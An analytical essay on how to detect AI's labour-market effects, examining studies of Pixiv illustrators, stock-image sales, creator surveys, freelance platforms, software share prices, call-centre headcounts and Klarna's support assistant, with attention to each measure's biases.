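Kim and colleagues compared Pixiv's illustrators with its comic artists. NovelAI's generator produced slightly different details each time, which doesn't matter in a single picture but spoils a comic, where a character's clothes have to stay the same from panel to panel. Only 4% of new comics in November 2022 were AI-generated. Comic artists could therefore serve as a comparison series, since a holiday or a change to the website should affect both groups. In simplified form, the estimated effect is

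(illustrators' uploads after ÷ before) / (comic artists' uploads after ÷ before) − 1.

For example, if illustrators' uploads fell to 81% of their earlier level and comic artists' to 90%, the effect would be −10%. The actual estimate was −10.1% over the first six months, based on data from about 675,000 illustrators and 60,000 comic artists who had posted before the launch. The full model also adjusted for differences between individual artists and changes in the popularity of particular series.

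Viewers' attention fell much more. Pixiv's users bookmark pictures they like, and illustrations gained about 30% fewer bookmarks a month relative to comics. This matters financially because illustrators use attention to sell subscriptions, books and commissions.

To measure how much AI-made competition each illustrator faced, Kim and colleagues used the fact that most artists on Pixiv draw characters from existing series such as Pokémon. For each series, they calculated an "AI invasion" index:

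monthly AI illustrations by newcomers after the launch / monthly illustrations before the launch.

A series with 1,000 illustrations a month before the launch and 300 AI illustrations a month afterwards would score 0.3. An illustrator's score is the average series score of everything they posted before the launch. Someone who had drawn two pictures from that series and one from a series with no AI illustrations would score 0.2. The score excludes later work because artists who switched to safer subjects would otherwise appear less exposed than they were.

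The index was highest for the video game Genshin Impact and almost zero for the manga Jujutsu Kaisen. Across series, each 0.1 increase in the index was associated with about 11% fewer bookmarks per post. Uploads also fell more in series with a higher index, but only by about 1.5% for each 0.1, which was not quite statistically significant. Illustrators with the highest personal scores started drawing characters from more series and avoided the descriptive tags that AI users favoured.

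Kim and colleagues compare illustrators with comic artists, so their estimates overstate what illustrators lost if viewers who were tired of AI pictures moved to comics. They report a larger relative fall in uploads among commercial illustrators, meaning those who linked to shops or paid subscriptions (14.3%), than among the rest (9.4%). However, their coefficients imply that commercial comic artists increased their uploads by about 12% relative to other comic artists, which accounts for the difference. Measured against non-commercial comic artists, uploads fell by about 4% among commercial illustrators and 9% among the others. The study is therefore weak evidence that people who drew for money cut back most.

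Artists may also upload less as a protest. The art site DeviantArt added its own image generator in November 2022 and made members' artworks available for AI training by default. Lin found in *Hiding From Generative AI* that digital artists then published 21% fewer works, relative to artists who made crafts. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* attributes reduced activity on the site Lofter to what its AI policy led creators to believe about its commitment to them. Protest is a less convincing explanation for Pixiv, because the generator belonged to another company and a protest by illustrators would not directly explain why viewers bookmarked fewer pictures.

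Fewer than 0.5% of established illustrators switched to using mainly AI. Newcomers made about 90% of the AI illustrations, and newcomers who used AI posted about 15 illustrations a month each, compared with 1.6 for established illustrators. A survey asking established illustrators whether they used AI would therefore have shown almost no change. Measuring AI use within an occupation can miss a disruption when the competition comes from outside it.

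### Stock images

*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) uses data on sales rather than bookmarks. The data come from a large marketplace for stock images, the ready-made photographs and illustrations that businesses license for articles and brochures. In December 2022 the marketplace began accepting AI images if sellers labelled them, but it kept its ban for some subjects, partly because of legal concerns about brand names. Goldberg and Lam compared subjects that were open to AI images with those that remained closed. Their sample contained 3.2 million images from 62,000 producers, according to *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025).

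Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, presented revised estimates a year later:

| Effect of admitting AI images | May 2025 estimate | May 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +78% | +136% |
| Active artists | +88% | +47% |
| Active artists not using AI | −23% | −29% |
| Total sales | +39% | +82% |

The direction of each effect stayed the same, but the sizes changed so much that neither set of figures should be taken as precise. In the 2026 version, sales of images made without AI fell by 28%.

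Someone watching only total sales would have seen a boom and missed the drop in sales of images made without AI. The 2026 estimates imply that a market that would have had 100 sales without AI images had 182 with them, of which only 72 were of images made without AI. Prices would not have shown the drop either, because the marketplace kept its policy of charging the same for every image.

An early study of commissions, *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023), found a better result for artists. Orders and revenue rose on a commission platform after an image model leaked, mainly because of cheap personal orders, and established artists won 97% of the orders. Demand for these pictures was evidently elastic, as it had been for cloth. The paper suggests that clients still needed artists because AI could not make small changes to a picture by itself. That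 explanation became less convincing in March 2025, when OpenAI released a feature that could redraw a user's own image in another style. The growth in commissions may therefore have been temporary, like the growth in bank tellers.

### Pay and employment

*The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025; published in the Journal of Cultural Economics in 2026) compares artistic occupations with high and low AI exposure, using official US data from 2017 to 2024. It uses both an employer survey and a household survey that covers freelancers better. Makridis found little evidence that earnings in the more exposed occupations had fallen by 2023. Employment in those occupations grew more slowly in 2023 in some versions of the analysis but not in others. In a summary for the Association for Cultural Economics International, Makridis adds that working hours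 responded more clearly than earnings, possibly because artists were producing more drafts without being paid more.

These results are weak evidence about illustrators, because Makridis used the Eloundou exposure scores, which cover language models, and illustrators compete with image generators. Writers probably score higher than illustrators, so illustrators may be in the less exposed group. If they are, a fall in their pay would make the more exposed occupations look better by comparison, and the analysis could find no harm even if illustrators were doing badly. *Post-ChatGPT* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026), an account from Makridis's own university, is subtitled "Jobs stayed, tasks changed", which is too strong a claim about illustrators. Makridis is more careful, and warns that workers may be displaced even if earnings don't collapse. He expects early damage to appear in hiring,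 contracts and bargaining.

### Surveys of creators

Researchers can survey freelancers directly about lost work. In January 2024 the Society of Authors, a British association, surveyed its 12,500 members and other authors and received 787 responses. The European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024) reports that 26% of illustrators and 36% of translators had already lost work because of generative AI.

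In January 2026 the society and four other British organisations published *Brave New World?*, a report that calls for consent and payment when AI companies use creative work. It draws on evidence from more than 10,000 creators, according to Creative Boom's *Brave New World?*, but some of that evidence was not new. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Creative Industries Call for an AI Regulatory Framework* gives the report's figures for cancelled or redirected commissions as 36% of literary translators and 26% of the society's illustrators, the same as in 2024. The Independent gives the figure for illustrators as nearly a third, which was probably not new either, since Doran's *It is time for image-makers to get organised to protect themselves* had already cited 32% in 2025. None of these figures is a repeated measurement, so they are not evidence of a plateau since 2024 or of a rise from 26% to 32%.

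The Association of Photographers, which Doran runs and which co-published the report, did repeat its own survey. Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work to* (2026) reports that the share of respondents who had lost commissions to AI was 58% in both 2025 and 2026, but the average reported loss rose from £14,400 to £34,900.

The share of photographers who have lost work can stop rising while the damage grows, because it counts a photographer who has lost one commission the same as one who has lost ten. Suppose that 58 out of 100 photographers each lose one £5,000 job in the first year, and the same 58 each lose three in the second. The losses triple but the share stays at 58%, perhaps because the other 42 do work that AI can't replace, such as photographing weddings. Photographers who give up the profession may also leave the association, which removes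 some of the worst affected from later surveys. Asking whether people have lost any work is therefore most useful at the start of a disruption, and later surveys need to measure how much they have lost.

About 600 of the association's 3,000 members answered in 2026, so 58% is roughly 348 people. If none of the other 2,400 members had lost work, the true share would be 12%, and if all of them had, it would be 92%. In general, if a share *r* of members respond and a share *s* of them report a loss, the true share lies between

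*rs* and *rs* + (1 − *r*).

Surveying a larger association would not narrow this range unless a higher proportion of members answered. The 58% figure is probably too high, because people who have lost work have more reason to answer a survey about AI. If they were three times as likely to respond as other members, 58% of respondents would correspond to only 32% of members. The survey still shows that several hundred professional photographers blame AI for lost commissions, which no official statistic records.

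Repeating a survey removes some of this bias if the same kinds of people answer each time. The rise in losses is therefore better evidence than the 58% figure, but a few respondents claiming very large losses could account for much of it. Photographers also have to guess which jobs they would have won without AI. Respondents also said their income had risen by 10%, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI*. The two figures are somewhat hard to reconcile, although photographers could have lost some jobs to AI and found better-paid ones.

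The published numbers also need checking. The Association of Photographers' press release *Brave New World?* (2026) states that income is "down by 142%", which is impossible; 142% is the increase in the average loss. The association also reported a 65% fall in licensed images, although the average per person fell 54%, from 10,500 to 4,800. The 65% matches the fall in total images, from 1.8 million to 628,000, given in PhotoWorkout's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to AI* (2026). Dividing these totals by the averages suggests that about 170 people answered the question in 2025 and 130 in 2026, so part of the fall in the total probably came from having fewer answers.

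Results from other surveys vary widely. About one in ten Japanese creatives had lost income to AI, according to The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI*. In *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) found that 54% of 378 visual artists, most of them in North America or Europe, said AI had reduced their income. Although they took care to recruit only professionals, the sample could still be self-selected. They found most participants through artists' online communities, and 99% of respondents disliked generative AI. They acknowledge that presenting the survey as a study of AI's impact may have attracted people with strong negative views.

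### Adobe's job postings

Adobe sells design software and AI image tools, so it has an interest in showing that AI is good for its customers. Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) reports that US job postings for creative professionals rose by 8%, from about 10,500 in September 2025 to 11,300 in April 2026.

The larger problem is that the two counts came from different sources. Adobe collected the first from Indeed and two portfolio sites, but took the second from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, because Indeed had changed its policy. Adobe discloses this, but the switch alone could have produced an 8% difference. Employers may also advertise more creative jobs in April than in September.

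Even a real increase in job ads could coincide with fewer commissions, because companies advertise permanent jobs but rarely single drawings. Some of Adobe's other findings are more credible because they go against its commercial interest. Several creatives reported less social media work because clients were generating it themselves, and 46% of US creative professionals were likely to call AI a threat to their profession.

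### From commissions to salaried jobs

AI reached illustration early, and the market reacted within months, much faster than in translation. Changes in the first six months can also be attributed to AI fairly well, because comics and the closed stock-image subjects provide comparison series.

Illustration's main weakness as a leading indicator is that the data arrive late. Kim and colleagues studied posts from 2022 and early 2023, but their paper is dated 2026. A monthly index of bookmarks or sales for images made without AI would be much faster, though the platforms would have to keep their rules stable or disclose every change. Kim and colleagues ended their analysis in March 2023 because Pixiv restricted mass uploads and changed how viewers could filter AI images that May.

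Illustrators' experience also seems unlikely to carry over to salaried work. A client can judge a picture in seconds and stop ordering from an illustrator without dismissing anyone. An employer may change staff designers' daily tasks before deciding how many designers to keep. In Jiang and colleagues' survey of artists, those whose clients or superiors discouraged AI were mostly freelancers or worked directly with clients, while those pressured to use it tended to have formal jobs. Queen Mary University of London's survey of UK creative workers found that freelancers and others in non-standard work faced the highest risks.

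Comic artists, who posted on the same site and drew in the same style, largely escaped the first wave because of one technical limitation. A forecast in November 2022 that illustrators' losses would spread to comics within six months would have been wrong. Illustration is probably a better guide to other work that clients buy by the piece, including image work on freelance platforms, than to office employment.

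## Freelance platforms and share prices

Businesses can stop buying almost anything they order on freelance websites such as Upwork and Fiverr, from illustrations and blog posts to bug fixes, as soon as they no longer need it. Ramp's *AI's first substitution* explains that companies owe freelancers no severance and can let their contracts expire with little penalty. Freelance work also tends to consist of one well-defined task, whereas salaried jobs combine many, according to Brookings. Share prices can move even faster than freelance orders.

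### The first studies of freelancers

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) compared Upwork freelancers in the occupations most exposed to ChatGPT or image generators with freelancers in less affected occupations, before and after the tools were released. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) reports that, among writers who still received work, the number of jobs fell by 4.7% and monthly income by 5.1%.

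Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, in *Who is AI replacing?*, counted job posts instead. They used 1.4 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023 and compared work that AI could automate with work that needs manual skills. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding had fallen by 21% relative to manual work. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* gives separate figures for three types of work, and *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) adds one for images:

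| Type of work | Fall in posts relative to manual work |
|---|---|
| Writing | 30% |
| Software and web development | 21% |
| Image creation | 17% |
| Engineering | 10% |

These falls are much larger than the 5% in the Upwork study, partly because the 5% leaves out freelancers who found no work. The falls are also measured relative to manual work, so growth in manual work could account for part of them. The evidence on images is less consistent than it appears in the table, since *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* describes another early study of Upwork that found no effect on image work.

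A strong record did not protect freelancers. Hui says in INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* that for every 1% more a freelancer had earned in the past, job opportunities fell by an additional 0.5% and monthly income by an additional 1.7%. The income figure can't hold at all earnings levels. If it did, a freelancer who had earned twice as much as another would have lost roughly a further 70% of their income, when the typical loss was about 5%. The direction of the result is more credible than its size. Higher-earning freelancers may have lost more because AI helped cheaper ones produce work nearly as good as the best, so clients stopped paying extra.

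### Growing and shrinking skills

Later research separates the skills that AI replaces from those it makes more useful. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* summarises a 2025 study by Teutloff and colleagues, which found that demand for writing and translation fell, most sharply for short jobs. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, puts these falls at 20% to 50%. Experienced machine learning programmers got more work, but beginners in the field got less. Experience therefore seems to have helped freelancers whose skills were in growing demand, but not those whose skills AI could replace.

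Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, compared 63 categories of work on Upwork with what people do in ChatGPT. They divided each category's share of ChatGPT use in late 2025 by its share of Upwork posts in early 2023, so a ratio above 1 means the work is more prominent in ChatGPT than it was on Upwork. If people were simply replacing freelancers with ChatGPT, categories with high ratios should have lost share on Upwork and those with low ratios should have gained. 43 of the 63 categories fit this pattern. Errors in the 2023 shares would tend to hide the pattern rather than create it, because a category whose 2023 share was overstated would have too low a ratio and would also appear to decline.

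Content writing had a high ratio, and posts for it fell at more than twice the rate of Upwork posts overall between early 2023 and early 2025. Its share of posts then fell from about 1.8% to 1.3% over the next year. Video and animation posts grew by about a third relative to the whole site. But six categories gained share despite a high ratio, and 14 lost share despite a low one. Share can also shift between categories for reasons unrelated to AI. In the year to early 2026, web development lost 2.0 percentage points of Upwork's posts while mobile development gained 2.3. Someone who tracked only web developers could have mistaken this shift between two kinds of programming for a collapse in programming work.

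OpenAI and Upwork produced this study together, and both benefit from its conclusion that clients still need freelancers, increasingly for larger projects that involve AI. The figures on writing are more credible because they are bad news for Upwork.

Fiverr's total revenue would not have shown that the site was losing buyers. The Financial Express' *How artificial intelligence is dismantling the freelancer economy's lower rungs* reports that Fiverr lost more than a quarter of its buyers between early 2023 and the end of 2025, while spending per buyer rose 41%. If it had lost exactly a quarter, total spending would have risen by about 6%.

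### Where the money went

Stevens works at Ramp, which handles companies' card payments and invoices, so he could track the spending of clients that were paying for freelance work in early 2022. Freelance sites' share of these firms' spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from nothing to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that bought freelance work in spring 2022 bought none in spring 2025.

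Some of these firms would have stopped buying freelance work anyway, since a company that has paid for a logo doesn't need another one every year. We would still need to compare them with an earlier group, such as firms that bought freelance work in 2018, to see how many of those had stopped by 2021.

Stevens also compared firms by how heavily they had relied on freelance sites. By 2025 the heaviest users had cut freelance work's share of their spending by 15 percentage points more than the lightest users, and raised AI's share by 0.8 points more. He estimates that the heaviest users spent an extra three cents on AI for each dollar they cut from freelance work, although dividing the two share changes gives about five cents. For more moderate users, he estimates thirty cents.

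Three cents of AI didn't necessarily do a dollar's worth of work, because a firm may have dropped the work entirely or given it to employees whose time doesn't appear in the figures. The heaviest users had spent an unusually large amount on freelancers in late 2021, so their spending may have started to fall before ChatGPT. Ramp sells software for controlling company spending, so a finding of large savings suits its business. Stevens is more cautious about jobs, and says the findings do not imply that AI will replace labour in aggregate.

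### Whether salaried staff followed

Freelance sites would be a valuable leading indicator if salaried workers in the same occupations later lost work in the same order. So far the evidence for this is limited. Copilot reduced hiring of technical staff at the firms Raymond and Dillon studied, which fits the earlier fall in freelance coding. But programmers' vacancies were already falling for other reasons, and the same slump could have reduced both freelance coding and technical hiring. In 2023, when freelance writing had already dropped sharply, Makridis found little evidence of lower earnings in the more exposed artistic occupations.

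In 2023, freelance data was also a poor guide to which employees would be affected. The most successful freelancers on Upwork lost the most, but payroll research that Stevens cites found sharp losses among early-career employees in exposed occupations, while employment of experienced workers was broadly stable.

Freelance work can also disappear because employees take it over. Chin and colleagues report that 43.5% of work-related ChatGPT messages about occupation-specific tasks concern tasks from an occupation other than the user's. A marketing manager who drafts a blog post with ChatGPT takes work from a freelance writer and adds it to a salaried job. A fall in freelance orders would then be a poor reason to expect layoffs in marketing.

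A fair test would measure how much each of Upwork's 63 categories had declined by the end of 2024, then check whether those declines predict salaried hiring in the matching occupations in 2025 and 2026 better than exposure scores do. Comparing only writing, software and engineering would prove little, because three occupations would match the predicted order by chance one time in six.

### What a share price measures

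A share is a claim on a company's future profits, so its price depends on what investors expect those profits to be. In a simple model, the price is

*P* = *D* / (*r* − *g*),

where *D* is next year's payment to shareholders, *r* is the annual return investors require and *g* is the growth they expect. If *D* is $5, *r* is 9% and *g* is 4%, the share is worth $100. If investors lower their growth forecast to 2%, the price falls to about $71, even if the company has not yet lost a single customer. Raising *r* to 11% has exactly the same effect, so higher interest rates can look like fear of AI.

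The formula for valuing a company's shares does not include employment. A company that replaces half its staff with AI may become more valuable, and its shares could rise on the day it announces the layoffs.

### Chegg

Chegg, an American company, sold students subscriptions to homework answers. On May 1, 2023, its chief executive, Dan Rosensweig, said that ChatGPT was slowing the growth in new customers. The next day the shares lost almost half their value and closed at about $9.

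Investors were right to mark down Chegg's shares in 2023, and if anything they were too optimistic. Chegg's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $77.7 million, 43% less than a year earlier, according to StockStory (2025). That autumn the company announced that it would cut 388 jobs, about 45% of its remaining workforce, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chegg Earnings* reports. By November the shares cost $0.91, 90% less than after the 2023 fall. That fall came more than two years before the largest job cut.

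The cause of Chegg's 2023 fall could not have been identified from the share price alone. Its shares had also lost nearly half of their value in a single day in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, when the company blamed weak college enrolment. The 2023 fall was informative because Rosensweig admitted that customers were behaving differently, and he had no commercial reason to invent this. Investors also generalised from Chegg too quickly. Shares in the British education company Pearson fell by about 15% on the same day but had recovered by the end of the year.

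### The software sell-off of 2026

On January 30, 2026, Anthropic released plug-ins that let its Claude Cowork agent carry out legal, sales, marketing and data analysis tasks. The following Tuesday, shares in Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, fell by nearly 18%. *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that shares in Thomson Reuters' European competitors RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell by 14% and about 13%. Investors also feared that companies would use AI to write their own software instead of buying it. The S&P 500 software index lost about $1 trillion in just over a week, according to Singh and Ahmed. *US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade* (Sunil, 2026) puts the index's total fall from late January to April at more than 26%. The plug-ins were not the only cause, because shares in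 several large software companies had been falling since late October (BNN Bloomberg, 2026).

Revenues have not fallen along with share prices. Thomson Reuters (2026) reports that its third-quarter revenue rose 10% from a year earlier, and that its revenue from legal professionals rose 9%. RELX's underlying revenue grew 7% in the first nine months of the year, according to dpa-AFX's *RELX PLC 9-month Underlying Revenue Rises; Confirms FY26 Outlook* (2026). Cailian Press' *美股软件板块也将迎来“业绩大考” 夏季狂飙能否延续？* (2026) reports that only one of the first 13 large software companies to publish results that summer had less revenue than analysts expected.

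The shares recovered in the second half of the year. In early October the software index reached its highest level since November 2025. Herbert (2026), in *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي*, reports that by late November the index was slightly below where it had started the year. Salesforce and Adobe were still down more than 30% and Intuit 58%, while the security company CrowdStrike was up 72%. Investors had meanwhile begun to sell shares in chipmakers, which only months earlier they had treated as the safe way to bet on AI.

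The sell-off was a false alarm as a warning of lost revenue within nine months, but the recovery does not prove the fears wrong. CFi.CN's *AI驱动软件股估值修复 基础设施与网络安全领涨* (2026) reports that the median software share rose 45% between the end of June and early October, while expected earnings per share rose only 8%. Most of the increase came from investors paying more for each dollar of expected earnings. Nine months is also a short test for companies that sell subscriptions. Recurring revenue is 88% of Thomson Reuters' total, and many customers who want to leave have to wait until their contracts end. One strategist quoted by Sunil expects the real test in the second half of 2027, when more data centre capacity could make AI coding a bigger threat.

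### Why prices give false alarms

A fall in a company's share price can look like a false alarm even when investors have judged the risk correctly. Suppose they see a one in four chance that AI will make the company worthless, and expect nothing to change otherwise. The price should then fall by 25%. If they are right about the odds, the company will survive three times out of four, so an alarm based on such falls would have a positive predictive value of only 25%.

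Chegg was also an easier case than the software industry. It depended heavily on one product, ChatGPT offered students a free alternative, and the company had already noticed the effect on its customers. When software shares fell in February 2026, investors were reacting to the launch of a product that few customers had used. The software industry also includes companies that gain from AI, such as security firms whose customers need protection from AI-assisted attacks. The falls in different software companies' shares were not separate warnings, because the same investors were selling them all in response to the same news.

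To find out what investors think of one company, one has to remove what happened to its industry:

abnormal return = *R*(company) − β × *R*(industry),

where *R* is the percentage change in price and β is how much the company's shares usually move when the industry moves by 1%. Taking β as 1 for simplicity, Thomson Reuters' fall of 18% on February 3 was about 4.5 points worse than the average of RELX and Wolters Kluwer. Measured against the S&P 500, which fell by 0.84%, it was about 17 points worse. The larger figure mostly reflects worry about legal information companies in general, and only the smaller one is specific to Thomson Reuters. By the same method, nearly all of Intuit's 58% loss for the year was specific to Intuit, so its customer numbers deserve more attention than the software index does.

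A tracker could count a fall in share price as an alarm only if the company also reports losing customers to AI. This rule would have counted Chegg's fall and excluded Thomson Reuters's, but it would still have to work on new cases.

Software companies also have data on paid user accounts, which are tied more directly to employment than share prices are. Many of these companies charge for each user, and Sunil reports that analysts feared they would lose revenue if AI reduced their customers' workforces. If employers do cut office staff, the number of paid accounts at existing customers should fall as contracts come up for renewal. A regular count could show that fall, although employers can also cancel accounts when they switch to another product.

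## Customer support

Customer support employs far more people than translation or illustration, and most are on a payroll. Sellers (2026), in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, recalls that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted customer support would be "totally gone". Rogelberg, in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, cites a Brookings estimate that 86% of a customer service representative's tasks have high potential for automation. Yet the available counts conflict on whether the workforce is shrinking.

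### A global count from online profiles

Global call-centre headcount is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs. Headcount was lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters. These are the only year-over-year declines in 70 quarterly readings since 2009, and the latest was the steepest.

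The eight falls are closer to two independent observations than to eight, because year-on-year comparisons overlap. If headcount dropped once and then stayed level, it would be below the previous year's figure for four quarters in a row. Year-on-year comparisons also delay the signal. Seventy quarters from the start of 2009 run to June 2026, so the first of the eight falls came in September 2024, nine months after the peak.

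No government counts the world's call-centre workers, so Revelio estimates their number from public professional profiles of the kind people post on LinkedIn. WRDS's *Revelio Labs* describes a database of more than 1.1 billion profiles with monthly updates. Many workers have no profile, and Revelio Labs' *Methodologies* explains how the company corrects for this. Each profile stands for

1 / (*a* × *b*)

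people, where *a* reflects how likely people in that occupation are to have a profile and *b* does the same for the country. If *a* were 40% and *b* 50%, each profile would count as five workers.

Revelio has detailed official figures by occupation only for the United States. It extrapolates to other countries using statistics from the International Labour Organization, and assumes that the occupation and country effects are independent. That assumption is doubtful for call centres. An agent in Manila who speaks English to American customers may be much more likely to have a profile than Revelio's method implies, which would make the Philippine estimate too high. The trend would be wrong only if the error changed, for example because new agents had become less likely to create profiles.

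People are also slow to update their profiles, especially after a layoff. Revelio therefore predicts the job changes that people have not yet reported, based on how incomplete its earlier snapshots were. The most recent quarter, which shows the steepest fall, depends most on these predictions, so it is the least certain. The data are still useful when official data are unavailable. The Richmond Fed's *Public and Private Labor Market Data* lists Revelio among three prominent private sources that substituted for official statistics during a US government shutdown.

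Revelio's best evidence that something specific happened to call centres comes from comparing them with other office work in middle-income countries. Call-centre headcount there moved with other office and administrative jobs until ChatGPT's release, then stalled or declined while other white-collar work kept growing, so a general slump in office work can't explain the difference.

The global total also helps to rule out offshoring, which confounds every national count. If a company moves a job from Ohio to Manila, American employment falls and Philippine employment rises, but the world total stays the same, so offshoring alone could not have caused a global decline.

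### Growth in the Philippines

The Philippines is the world's largest employer of call-centre workers, and its outsourcing industry is still growing. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), by the economist JC Punongbayan, gives the industry association's figures for 2025. Contact centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers that year, a 3.7% increase to 1.68 million.

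Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, argues that AI is causing this growth. Rogelberg reports his view that cheaper calls lead companies to buy more of them, so the technology expected to shrink the industry is "fueling its expansion". The same argument from elastic demand held for weavers. But the head of TaskUs, a large outsourcing company, has said that AI agents could cut support costs by 25% to 50%. If the work needed that much less labour, demand would have to grow by 33% to 100% to keep everyone employed.

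Slok's own figures don't suggest that AI caused the growth. He says Philippine call-centre employment nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million, which works out at 7% or 8% a year. Growth of 3.7% in 2025 was therefore a slowdown, although large industries often grow more slowly than small ones. His total also seems to cover the whole outsourcing industry, which employed about 1.9 million people and includes IT services.

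Slok also points out that Philippine unemployment fell from 9% in 2021 to about 5% in July 2026. But in a labour force of about 50 million, unemployment would rise by only about 0.4 percentage points if the outsourcing industry lost a tenth of its jobs and none of those workers found other work. Recovery from the pandemic could easily have hidden a rise that small.

Punongbayan is more cautious, noting that employment might have grown faster without automation and that firms can eliminate some positions while adding others. He also doubts that the industry's lower targets are evidence of an AI shock. The original target of 2.5 million workers by 2028 would have required growth of 9.6% a year, while the revised best case of 2.14 million requires about 4%, close to what the industry achieved in 2025. Philippine hiring could also slow soon if American politicians pass the restrictions they have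 proposed on moving call-centre jobs abroad.

### A small decline in the United States

The number of customer service representatives in the US fell 3.7%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000, according to official figures that the location consultant Dennis Donovan cites in Contact Center Pipeline (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects a 5% decline over ten years, but Donovan thinks it could be closer to 10%.

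Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* reports that US customer service postings are about 10% below their pre-pandemic level, while postings overall remain above it. Pay growth has also stalled since May 2025. According to the Korean news site Newsway, Goldman Sachs found in August 2026 that job growth across countries had slowed more in industries with greater exposure to AI, that call centres were a clear case, and that the pattern was most visible in Germany, Australia and the US.

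Employers hardly need layoffs to shrink this workforce. Donovan puts annual turnover in US contact centres at 30% to 45% and estimates that employers have to fill more than 750,000 replacement positions a year. The entire official decline of 106,000 is equal to about seven weeks of that hiring. In general, if a share *t* of workers leave each year and an employer wants to shrink by a share *g*, it has to cut hiring by

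*g* / *t*.

With turnover of 40%, a company can reduce headcount by 2% without layoffs by hiring 5% fewer people. Hiring is therefore a more sensitive measure than headcount.

Some alarming comparisons come from mixing definitions. Simple AI's *The Contact Center Workforce Just Hit Its 2034 Forecast, Nine Years Early* compares a private count of 2,595,750 customer-contact workers in 2025 with the official projection for 2034. But that count is 157,000 below the official figure Donovan gives, and the official figure has fallen by less than that since 2023. Simple AI sells software to contact centres, so it benefits if managers think the change is urgent.

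### How the counts fit together

| Source | Who is counted | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Revelio Labs | Call-centre workers worldwide, estimated from profiles | −5.3% since December 2023 |
| Philippine industry association | Workers in contact centres and other outsourced business services | +3.7% in 2025 |
| Contact Center Pipeline | US customer service representatives in all industries | −3.7% since 2023 |

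The global and Philippine figures can both be right. Revelio's global figure is an average decline of about 2.2% a year. If the Philippines had a tenth of the world's call-centre jobs and those jobs grew by 3.7% in a year, a 2.9% fall elsewhere would still produce that global decline. American companies may also have moved some jobs to the Philippines, as people expected in the 2000s.

This doesn't fully resolve the conflict, because Revelio found that call centres had stalled or declined in middle-income countries too. Different definitions could explain the rest, since the Philippine figure includes outsourced office work such as bookkeeping. For example, if a million of the segment's 1.62 million workers dealt with customers at the start of 2025, and their number fell by 2% while the segment's other services added 80,000 jobs, the segment would still have grown by 60,000.

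Outsourcing companies can also grow without any increase in support work. If a bank closes its own contact centre and hires an outsourcer, the outsourcer adds jobs while the bank cuts them. Contact Center Pipeline reports that Donovan expects companies to do this increasingly. The number of people outsourcers employ could then rise even while total support employment fell.

For now, the evidence favours a small global decline in customer support jobs over continued growth, mainly because Revelio counts people in the occupation, while the Philippine association counts everyone in the industry. Separate counts of people who answer customers, in the Philippines and elsewhere, would resolve most of the uncertainty, but no one has published them yet.

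### Klarna

Employers' statements could give earlier warning than any of these counts. The most famous came from Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments. In February 2024, Klarna announced that its new assistant, built with OpenAI, was handling two-thirds of customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents (Fortune, 2024). It said that conversations took two minutes instead of 11 and that repeat inquiries had dropped by 25%, and it expected to gain $40 million in profit that year.

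None of those 700 agents worked for Klarna. In CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, explained that the company bought support from outside suppliers and now needed a little over 2,000 agents, down from 3,000 on average. The $40 million was the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for suppliers and what it now expected to pay. Klarna stopped hiring its own staff in October 2023. It had laid off about 800 people in 2022, but for other reasons, and none of them were support agents.

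The figures also show how easy it is to overestimate the labour AI saves. The assistant handled two-thirds of chats, but 700 agents were only 23% of the 3,000. Presumably this is partly because customers also phone and write, and partly because the assistant took the easiest questions. Gergely Orosz, an engineer who tested it, called it basically a filter on the way to human support.

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had put too much weight on cost, which had led to "lower quality", and that customers should always be able to reach a person. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that the recruitment drive had so far produced two freelance agents. Klarna was still not replacing employees who left and described itself as "very much still AI-first", although many people took Siemiatkowski's comments as an admission that the experiment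 had failed.

By November 2025 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. But Customer Experience Dive pointed out that customer service and operations had cost $50 million in the third quarter, up from $42 million a year earlier. Klarna had 32% more active users by then, so the cost per user had fallen by about 10%, a much smaller saving than the headlines in 2024 suggested.

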